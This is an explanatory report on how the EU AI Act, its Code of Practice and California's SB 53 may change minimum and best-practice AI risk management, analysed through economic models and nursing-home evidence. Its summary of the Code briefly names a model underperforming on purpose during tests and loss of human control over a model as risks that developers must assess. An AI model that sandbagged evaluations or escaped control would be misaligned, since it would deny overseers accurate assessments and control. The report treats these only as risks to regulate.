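# How regulation changes the minimum and the best practice in AI risk management

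## Floor, ceiling and the rules in question

General-purpose AI models can handle many kinds of task. The best known are the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build the most capable models try to work out how a model might cause serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks on a large scale, or acting outside its developer's control. Depending on what it finds, a developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, limit who can use it, guard its files against theft, or hold it back from release. This work is called AI risk management. For years developers decided for themselves how to do it, and some did far more than others.

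The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and a California law known as SB 53 has done so since January 2026. Supporters expect such laws to make developers more careful, but it is unclear which developers would change, and how. A rule might improve practice at the companies that do least and change nothing at the rest. It might lead the most careful companies to do more. It could also give a careful company a reason to put less in writing, since a regulator can now hold the company to what it writes.

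### Floor and ceiling

The floor here is the weakest risk management among the developers being compared, and the ceiling is the best that any developer has reached. Both terms describe actual practice, not legal limits. If nobody enforces a law, the floor can be well below the legal minimum. A "leading" developer is one near the ceiling and a "weaker" developer is one near the floor, regardless of how capable their models are.

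Suppose an assessor gives five developers scores of 10, 30, 50, 60 and 80 out of 100. A new law then sets a minimum equivalent to 40 points. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Floor | Ceiling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 46 |
| Only the lowest scores rise | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 54 |
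| All scores rise | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 62 |
| Scores bunch at the legal minimum | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 43 |
| The weakest firm leaves | – | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 57.5 |

The floor rises from 10 to 40 in all four cases, so someone who looked only at the worst developer would report the same success in each, including the one where scores bunch together and the average drops below its old level. When developer A leaves, the average ends up higher than if A had stayed and improved, although A has become no safer. If A has only stopped selling in the EU, the floor is 40 inside the EU but still 10 worldwide.

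A single score for each developer hides differences between practices. One developer may have the best security and another the best testing, so each practice has its own floor and ceiling. A plain average also counts every developer equally, even though a ten-point drop at the company with the most dangerous model could matter more than a thirty-point gain at a company whose model can do little harm.

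### Promises, conduct and risk

An assessor also has to decide whether to score promises, conduct or risk. Most of the public evidence concerns promises, especially safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. Conduct includes whether the tests took place, whether the testers had enough time and access, and whether a bad result delayed a release. Risk, meaning how likely harm is and how bad it would be, is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

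A law can move a company's written commitments, its conduct and the risk from its models in different directions. A company's lawyers might delete a promise of outside testing because a regulator could now enforce it, while its engineers continue the testing. Another company might copy the law's wording into its framework without changing what it does in the laboratory. Risk can grow even while conduct improves, if each new model adds more danger than the extra care removes.

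Regulators face a similar problem. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders about enforcement. As Uuk (2026) summarises it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results.

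### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act passed in 2024, and its strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". These models match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The duties fall on the "provider", here meaning the developer, of any such model placed on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

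Article 55 holds the core duties, and the wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an online edition of the Act that this non-profit maintains. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
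- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

That is nearly all the Article says about substance. A duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could mean a two-page memo or a year of work. In other industries, European standards bodies would write the detail, but that takes years, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) fills this gap. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models and ran the drafting. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, with input from more than 1,400 participants. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security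 chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models.

Developers must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signatories gain a recognised way to show compliance. Article 55 gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers who follow harmonised European standards, meaning that regulators would assume they also obey the Act. Those standards may one day replace the Code, but in the meantime the article says only that providers may "rely on" a code. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstated the gain from signing when it called it a presumption of conformity. Signing still has a practical benefit, because the Commission has said that it will concentrate its enforcement of signatories on whether they keep to the Code.

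A developer that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the developer works. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it must then meet the same requirements as a developer that never signed. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover,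 whichever is higher.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The chapter contains ten commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives them in full.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks, when during development it will run lighter tests, what safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, and keep the framework up to date.

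**Risk identification.** Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

It must then look for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.

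To analyze each risk, the signatory gathers background information, tests the model, traces how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a range of numbers or just a word such as "moderate".

The chapter requires testers to draw out as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario could, and to guard against the model underperforming on purpose. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more capable or risky than one already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the signatory must count the missing tests as added uncertainty.

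**Acceptance criteria.** A signatory needs a standard for deciding whether to go ahead. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It adds a safety margin for testing errors and for safeguards that may fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards, and reassess the risk.

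The chapter lets the company choose what level of risk is acceptable but requires it to justify the choice. CSET points out that the company must set this level in advance, so it cannot loosen it just before a launch. This helps, but two signatories could accept quite different levels of risk and both comply. The legal minimum is therefore much less precise than the 40 points in the invented example.

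**Mitigations.** Safety measures must be "appropriate" and hold up against people who try to defeat them. The chapter gives examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, or giving vetted users access first, but requires none of them.

The chapter is far more concrete on security. A signatory must plan for insiders and for outside attackers as capable as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The chapter doesn't name state intelligence services, but a signatory that expects them to attack must plan for them too. It also sets out specific measures, such as encrypting the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), though a signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than one whose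 parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

**Model report.** A company must send the AI Office a report on its model by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can judge the results themselves. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may file an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

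Outsiders will see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises the chapter for this. Limited publication also restricts research on the floor and the ceiling, because the best evidence of signatories' conduct goes to an office that must keep it confidential.

A company's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The remaining commitments cover responsibility inside the company and record-keeping. A company can meet the commitment on responsibility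 by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products.

The chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology *beyond* best practice. Signatories must carry out model tests, risk modelling and risk estimates that are at least state of the art. The legal minimum therefore moves with the ceiling, at least on paper. If a leading developer finds a better way to test for dangerous abilities, the other signatories may have to match it. How much this affects signatories in practice depends on who decides what the state of the art is. Each signatory decides first, and must be able to justify its decision if the AI Office asks.

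### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, ServiceNow, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. This count somewhat overstates how many companies the Safety and Security chapter's duties apply to, because a company can sign the chapter without having or planning a systemic-risk model. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models were already over the computing threshold. The drafters have urged the Commission to keep the scope narrow.

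xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code, as its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after it came out. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Kaplan objected to legal uncertainties and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission maintains that the Code creates no new duties. That is formally right, since a company that does not sign has to meet only the Act's requirements. Kaplan's objection has more force in practice, because the AI Office suggests that such a company measure itself against the Code anyway. When the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to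 change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) still described Meta as the notable exception among leading Western developers. Meta did sign a different EU code in July 2026, on labelling AI-generated content.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list. Like Meta, they must meet the Act's obligations for any systemic-risk model they place on the EU market.

### California's SB 53

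The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires less. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), these large developers must write, publish and implement a framework on catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover topics including risk assessment, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the company's internal use of its own models. The developer largely decides what to say on each topic, and the state then holds it to that text. The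 law sets no equivalent of a minimum worth 40 points, so a developer can lower its risk of breaching its framework by promising little in it. All covered developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report safety risks. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

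### From Seoul to August 2026

Before either law applied, the main common reference point was a set of voluntary commitments to set up risk management frameworks, which AI companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Only public pressure held the companies to these commitments. Prović sees the Code as building on the same ideas, with much more detail about which risks to test for, when to test and how to document the results.

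The steps from Seoul to enforcement came close together, so it is hard to tell why a developer changed its framework. One that rewrote its framework in the autumn of 2025 might have been keeping its Seoul commitments, complying with the AI Act, preparing for SB 53, or responding to its latest model.

- **May 2024:** AI companies make the Seoul commitments.
- **July 2024:** Work on the Code begins.
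- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties still to come.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code.
- **2 August 2025:** The Act's duties begin to apply to newly released general-purpose models. Models already on the market have until August 2027. For the first year the Commission promises to treat signatories that have not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.
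- **29 September 2025:** Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has by then postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but the powers over models start on schedule.

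## What economic models predict

A minimum quality standard is a legal lower limit on the quality of what firms may sell. Economists have long studied how the best firm in a market responds when such a standard forces the worst one to improve. Their answers depend on how firms compete, how many there are, and whether buyers can see quality. The models use invented costs and buyer tastes, so only the directions and rough proportions of their results carry over to AI.

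### Why the better firm might improve too

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models an industry where firms compete on quality and price, and higher quality costs more to develop. In the simplest version, two firms each choose a quality and pay for it up front, as with a research budget, and then compete on price. Buyers agree on which product is better but differ in how much they will pay for quality.

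The two firms have a reason to offer products of different quality. If the products were equally good, buyers would choose the cheaper one, and the firms would undercut each other until neither could recover its development costs. When quality differs, the firm with the better product can charge demanding buyers a high price while the other sells to the rest at a low price.

A minimum standard set between two competing firms' quality levels forces the lower-quality firm to improve. This narrows the quality gap, so the firms compete harder on price. The higher-quality firm already meets the standard, but it also improves to restore part of the gap, since restoring all of it would be too expensive. Ronnen found that both firms' quality rises, prices fall relative to quality, and more people buy.

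### A worked example

Suppose buyers' taste for quality, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A product of quality s at price p is worth θs − p to a buyer. Each buyer chooses whichever of the two products is worth more to them, or buys nothing if both are worth less than zero. Developing a product of quality s costs a firm s²/2, and serving an extra customer costs nothing.

Call the better firm's quality s_H, the weaker firm's s_L, and their ratio r = s_L/s_H. Firms choose quality knowing that a price contest will follow, so the calculation starts with prices. When each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, the prices are

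p_H = 2s_H(1 − r)/(4 − r) and p_L = s_L(1 − r)/(4 − r).

Both fall to zero as r approaches 1, which is the ruinous contest between equally good products. At these prices the better firm's revenue is 4s_H(1 − r)/(4 − r)². It raises its quality until a little more would add as much to its costs as to its revenue, which happens when

s_H = 4(4 − 3r + 2r²)/(4 − r)³.

The same reasoning for the weaker firm gives s_L = (4 − 7r)/(4 − r)³. With no standard, both conditions hold when r is about 0.19. If the law sets a minimum above the weaker firm's preferred quality, that firm meets the minimum exactly, and only the better firm's condition is left to solve. The table gives rounded results.

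| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.08 | Minimum of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker firm's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 | leaves |
| Better firm's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
| Weaker firm's price | 0.010 | 0.015 | – |
| Better firm's price | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| Share of people who buy | 79% | 81% | 50% |
| Weaker firm's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 | – |
| Better firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 | 0.0313 |
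| Buyers' gain, after paying | 0.0432 | 0.0528 | 0.0313 |
| Total gain to buyers and firms | 0.0692 | 0.0726 | 0.0625 |

A minimum quality of 0.08 raises the weaker firm's quality by two thirds and the better firm's by about 2.5 percent. The better firm improves, as Ronnen's argument implies, but in absolute terms its gain is only a fifth of the weaker firm's.

The weaker firm just breaks even at a minimum of about 0.096. At 0.10 it can't cover its development cost, so it leaves the market. With no rival to stay ahead of, the remaining firm chooses a quality of 0.25, slightly below what it offered before there was any law, and charges more for it. A small tightening of the standard therefore turns a gain for buyers into a loss. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the firms' costs, and Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, thinks regulators are unlikely to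 know them well enough.

### When the ceiling stays put or falls

Ronnen treats quality as a one-off expense. That fits some AI safety work, such as testing a model before release, but monitoring what users do with the model costs more the more they use it. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) studies costs that rise with use. A mild standard still tends to raise both firms' quality and lower the better firm's profit. However, the quality gap between the firms can also widen, according to a review of this literature in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009). This happens if the better firm's cost of serving each customer doesn't rise much faster than the weaker firm's as both improve. The better firm's quality then rises more than the weaker firm's, but prices rise by more than the extra quality is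 worth to some buyers.

The type of competition matters more. In some industries firms decide how much to produce, and prices settle at whatever level sells that amount. Motta (1993), in *Endogenous Quality Choice*, showed that firms compete less intensely in this setting, so their qualities start closer together. The better firm then has less of a gap to restore when a standard is introduced. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, worked out a case with the same tastes and costs as the example above. With no standard the qualities are 0.090 and 0.2519. A minimum of about 0.099 raises the higher quality only to 0.2523. Napel and Oldehaver calculate that the better firm never raises its quality by more than about 5.5 percent of the increase required of the weaker firm. Their formulas also imply that the weaker firm could survive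 a minimum of up to about 0.187, nearly twice the limit under price competition.

When firms compete in quantities, buyers as a group also gain from a minimum standard, but both firms lose profit, and their losses exceed the buyers' gains. Valletti (2000) therefore concluded in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* that even a mild standard lowers total welfare. AI developers compete on price, but they must also commit to data centres long before they know what they will charge, which is closer to competition in quantities. If the quantity model describes the industry better, a minimum standard would hardly change best practice.

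Regulation could even lower the best practice. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, describes a result by the economist Carlo Scarpa for three firms that compete on price. When the law forces the weakest firm to improve, the middle firm also improves to stay ahead of it. The top firm then faces closer competition, earns less from being the best, and cuts its quality to save money. Pezzino finds the opposite when firms compete on how much they produce. In that case, the top firm improves very slightly and the middle firm's quality falls.

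Garella reaches Scarpa's pessimistic result with only two firms, by assuming that buyers also have favourite brands. A firm's reward for extra quality then depends on how many customers it has. When the law forces the weaker firm to improve its product, some customers switch to it, and the better firm has less reason to invest. In one version of the model, the two qualities start at 0.156 and 0.356, and a minimum of 0.25 lowers the higher one to 0.344. Average quality can fall too. Garella's model may fit AI better than Ronnen's, since people choose among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for reasons such as habit, style and the software they already use.

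In all these models, regulation raises the minimum level of risk management, provided the weaker firm complies and stays in business. Best practice rises in some models and falls in others, but in each worked example it changes much less than the minimum.

### Buyers who cannot see safety

In Ronnen's analysis, the better firm improves because buyers notice quality and pay for it. An AI company's customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but they can't easily tell whether the company guards the model's files well or whether its tests would reveal that a model could help make a biological weapon. Much of the harm from such failures would also fall on people who aren't customers.

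If buyers can't see differences in safety, those differences don't soften price competition, and the better firm no longer has the reason to respond that Ronnen describes. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, shows that competition can even lower quality when buyers learn about it only after they have bought. A firm keeps its quality high only if a good reputation earns it a higher price, and competition for customers can eliminate that extra income. Kranton uses this to explain why industry associations that set standards and punish members may be useful.

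A standard can also affect firms by changing what buyers believe. In Garella's model, buyers can only guess at a new firm's quality. A minimum standard, even one below every firm's current practice, rules out the lowest quality they feared from the newcomer. The newcomer then invests more and the established firm invests less. If buyers are equally unsure about two similar firms, both may improve. For AI, this would require customers to care about safety and to trust that someone enforces the law.

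*Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) examines goods such as fruit and vegetables, whose buyers can't tell who produced them. All producers share one reputation, so each has little reason to protect it, and a minimum standard improves welfare. AI customers know who made their model, but a disaster caused by one developer would probably damage trust in the others. A careful developer therefore has some interest in its competitors' conduct.

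Customers also want things from an AI model that have little to do with safety. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) adds a basic benefit that buyers get from either product, whatever its quality. As this benefit grows relative to what people will pay for quality, the lower-quality firm first gains the larger market share and then the larger profit. Napel and Oldehaver report that a minimum standard raises the total gain in Kuhn's model only if the basic benefit is small. If "quality" means safety and the basic benefit is everything else a model can do, the less careful developer could well dominate the market, and a safety standard would be hard to justify by its benefits to customers.

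The case for a minimum standard would have to rest on harm to others. Ronnen favours standards for safety products for this reason. Lambertini and Tampieri show that outside harm can also overturn Valletti's finding. In their model, pollution grows with the industry's total sales, and a binding minimum raises welfare once the pollution is serious enough. The standard helps because firms sell slightly less, from 0.725 units in total to 0.723, whereas better AI safety should also make each use of an AI model less dangerous.

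Under price competition, sales rise instead, as in the worked example. Garella mentions a model of emission standards in which each product becomes cleaner but total pollution can rise because people buy more. A rule that made AI models safer and cheaper for what they offer could likewise lower the risk per use but increase the number of uses.

### Races to be first

AI developers also compete to reach powerful capabilities before their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams that differ in capability. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster, which every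 team values at zero. A number called enmity measures how much a team minds losing to another team's successful AI. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If two teams each know their own capability, the chance is 67 percent, because a team that knows it is behind takes more risks. Information about capability can therefore make a race more dangerous, which is an argument for keeping some disclosures confidential, such as the forecasts of future capability that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office.

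The paper has no regulator, but one is easy to add to the case where both teams know both capabilities. Suppose one team is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. With no law, the less capable team would drop all precautions if that could win it the race. The more capable team can stay ahead with a safety level of up to 0.3, the size of its lead. Now suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.5.

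| Who must meet the minimum | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | More capable team | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both teams | More capable team | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the less capable team | More capable team | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the more capable team | Less capable team | 0.2 | 80% |

When the law requires both teams to keep safety at 0.5 or higher, the more capable team raises its own to 0.8, because its lead of 0.3 lets it do so without falling behind. The same happens when the law covers only the less capable team. If the law covers only the more capable team, its competitor cuts safety to just under 0.2 and wins.

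A stricter law on the more capable team alone can reduce the danger. With a minimum of 0.8, the uncovered team still wins, but it can do so at a safety level of just under 0.5 because the covered team is now so slow. The chance of disaster is then about 50 percent, which is lower than with no law. In this version of the model, a law that covers only the more capable team increases the danger if the minimum is between one and two times that team's lead, and reduces it if the minimum is higher.

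In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a race needs regulation. Their developers work through a series of rounds towards a large prize and earn some income on the way. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Careless ones move s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. In each round, a careless developer may also be caught and lose that round's income. The researchers simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

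If the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and the outcome depends on the risk from carelessness, p, and the speed of careless developers relative to careful ones, s. Developers as a group do better when all are careful if p is above 1 − 1/s, because the risk then outweighs the gain in speed. But carefulness spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer also takes the prize from careful ones. If s is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

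- Above 0.78, developers are careful anyway and regulation changes nothing.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, all would gain if all were careful, but carelessness spreads. Regulation helps here.
- Below 0.33, Han and colleagues argue that forcing developers to be careful does harm, because it delays the benefits of AI for little reduction in risk.

The middle range grows as more developers join the race. When the prize is far away, income earned before reaching it matters more, and careful development usually spreads without intervention. Han and colleagues recommend looser monitoring in some long races where the risk is low.

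That advice depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. In another version of the model, the developers share the damage from a setback, but neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster could kill members of the public, the point at which carefulness is better for society would be lower than 0.33, possibly much lower.

The model also shows that a penalty can fail if a developer can still win the prize after being caught. Neither threshold for the short race includes the chance of getting caught, and the results for that race stayed the same even when Han and colleagues made a caught developer lose its income in all later rounds. The AI Act's fines might therefore matter very little to a company that expects to win a race worth trillions, even if they matter a great deal to one that thinks about this year's revenue.

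Although this model assumes that every careless developer is equally likely to be caught, its payoffs can show what happens when a law forces only one of two developers to be careful. In a short race with a prize of 1 per round, the other developer can be careful too and get 0.5, or cut corners and get 1.5 × (1 − p). At p = 0.6, cutting corners yields 0.6 and is the better choice, so the law halves the number of careless developers but the remaining one takes the prize. Above p = 0.67, the unregulated developer also prefers to be careful, so between 0.67 and 0.78 regulating one developer is enough to make both careful.

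In both models, a partial law can help or backfire, depending on whom it covers and how much a developer's carelessness endangers the developer itself. The AI Act's reach depends partly on whether a company would rather leave the EU market than comply.

### Why a leading developer might want the rule

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its competitors' costs more. The competitors then sell less or charge more, and the firm gains more from this than it pays. Regulation can have this effect. A company that already has a large safety team spends little more when the law requires one, while a competitor without one has to hire a whole team.

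In the worked example, a minimum of 0.08 lowers the better firm's profit from 0.0244 to 0.0190, but a minimum of 0.10 raises it to 0.0313 because its competitor has left the market. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore lobby against the lower minimum and for the higher one. *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) found that a standard can also make predation possible, in which a firm acts to drive a competitor out.

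A leading firm can also weaken a standard by committing to a quality level before the regulator acts. In the model in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), the regulator responds to this commitment with a weaker standard than it would otherwise have chosen, and welfare falls. This could have happened in AI, because AI companies published safety frameworks before the EU and California wrote their rules.

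Governments may have selfish reasons to regulate strictly. According to Edwards's *Mutual Recognition versus National Treatment of Standards*, countries that set rules separately tend to regulate too strictly, because doing so can shift profits from foreign firms to domestic ones. This happens only if producers can meet different standards in different countries. Petropoulou (2008) also finds, in *International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners' Dilemma*, that two governments acting separately can end up with inefficient standards. Critics of the EU could cite these results, since most frontier AI developers are American.

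A rule that benefits the surviving firm can also benefit the public. In the worked example, the minimum of 0.10 leaves buyers and firms together about 0.0067 worse off than with no law, so the public gains if the weaker firm's departure spares other people more harm than that. A careful AI developer might support a law because it hurts competitors, because it lets the developer be careful without losing the race, or because it reduces the danger, and may not know which reason weighs most. The law's value depends on how much harm it prevents and what it costs, and who supports it is weak evidence about either.

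The details of a rule affect how plausible the self-interested explanation is. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to only a few companies, so they are of little use for holding back start-ups, though they could hurt other large developers. The Code's flexibility about security measures also makes it harder for one company to force its own methods on the rest.

But the Code's minimum can move with the state of the art. That gives a leading developer an extra reason to improve, because its competitors may have to follow. It could also give a developer a reason to keep a costly new method secret, because once the method is known, the developer might have to keep using it. The models above can't show which motive is stronger, because their standards stay fixed once the regulator has set them.

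### Predictions that evidence could test

The models lead to different expectations about what happens once a rule applies.

| Situation | Floor | Ceiling | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms compete on price and buyers can see safety | Rises | Rises by less, after weaker developers improve | The gap narrows and the leading developer's profit falls |
| Firms compete in quantities | Rises | Hardly moves | Both firms' profits fall |
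| There are three firms competing on price, or buyers have favourite brands | Rises | Falls a little | The leading developer spends less on safety |
| Buyers can't see safety | Rises as far as regulators can check | Rises only where outsiders can see the difference | Practices that outsiders can check improve most |
| The law covers every developer in a race | Rises | Can rise well above the minimum | The most capable developer becomes more careful |
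| The law covers only some developers in a race | Rises among those covered | Depends on who is covered | Covered developers ask for relief if others pull ahead |
| The standard is too costly for the weakest firm | Rises because that firm leaves | Falls slightly | The survivor raises its prices and profits |

The minimum rises in almost every row of the table, so a rising minimum can't show which economic model is right. Changes in best practice are more informative, especially their timing. If leading developers improve only after weaker ones catch up, that fits Ronnen's argument. If they improve before the rule applies, or in a region without one, the cause is probably something else, such as more dangerous AI models or public pressure.

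Data on profits would help separate the first two rows from the last, but few AI developers publish accounts detailed enough to show what a safety rule cost them. Their lobbying is better documented. A company that mainly wants to burden its competitors should support requirements close to what it already does and oppose those that would cost it as much as anyone else. If it mainly wants relief from a race, it should care most about whether the rules cover its competitors, and accept costly duties if they do.

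The models also treat quality as something a firm either delivers or doesn't, but most of the evidence on AI consists of written promises. If developers promise less once a regulator can enforce those promises, best practice will appear to decline, as in the third row, even if developers behave the same way as before.

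## What earlier regulation did in other industries

Nursing homes, child care centres and paper mills had to meet legal minimums long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured how weaker and stronger firms responded. Nursing homes are the closest thing to a test of the economic models, because their staff hours are easy to count and US states have changed their rules at different times, so researchers can compare homes in one state with homes in another.

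### Weak nursing homes improved and strong ones cut back

American nursing homes employ registered nurses, who have the most training; licensed practical nurses, who have less; and nurse aides, who have about 75 hours of training and give most of the daily care. Regulators measure staffing in hours of care per resident per day. New Mexico set a minimum of 2.5 hours in August 2000, and Vermont set one of 3.0 hours in December 2001. Neither state had set a minimum for total hours before, and both gave homes little time to prepare.

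In *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing*, Bowblis and Ghattas (2016) sorted 114 nursing homes by how their earlier staffing compared with a new minimum, then followed them for four years after the minimum took effect. Their comparison group was the homes that started at the minimum or up to 10 percent above it. These homes had no need to change their staffing, and on average they didn't.

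| | Below the minimum | Up to 10% above | More than 10% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average staffing before the rule | About 0.2 hours below the minimum | Slightly above it | About 0.9 hours above it |
| Change in staffing, relative to the comparison group | +0.31 hours | – | −0.30 hours |
| Change in the two kinds of licensed nurse as a share of staff, relative to the comparison group | −4.3 points | – | No clear change |
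| Homes that closed | 4 of 46 | 1 of 22 | 5 of 46 |

The weaker homes gained about 19 minutes of care per resident per day, and the stronger ones lost about 18. This looks more like Scarpa's result, in which the top firm cuts quality, than Ronnen's model, which predicts that the better firm will improve too. The stronger homes still ended up roughly 0.6 hours above the minimum. These figures are group averages, so the stronger homes' average could have fallen even if the single best home stayed as good as it was.

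The law may not explain all of the narrowing. Staffing fluctuates, so homes that reported unusually high or low numbers at two or three inspections will probably report numbers closer to the average later. The gap between homes sorted by past staffing would therefore shrink somewhat even without the law. The pattern held when Bowblis and Ghattas sorted the homes in other ways, for instance by their first inspection alone. When they compared the homes with those in four nearby states that had no new rule, the high- and low-staffing groups still moved in the same directions, but neither change was statistically significant.

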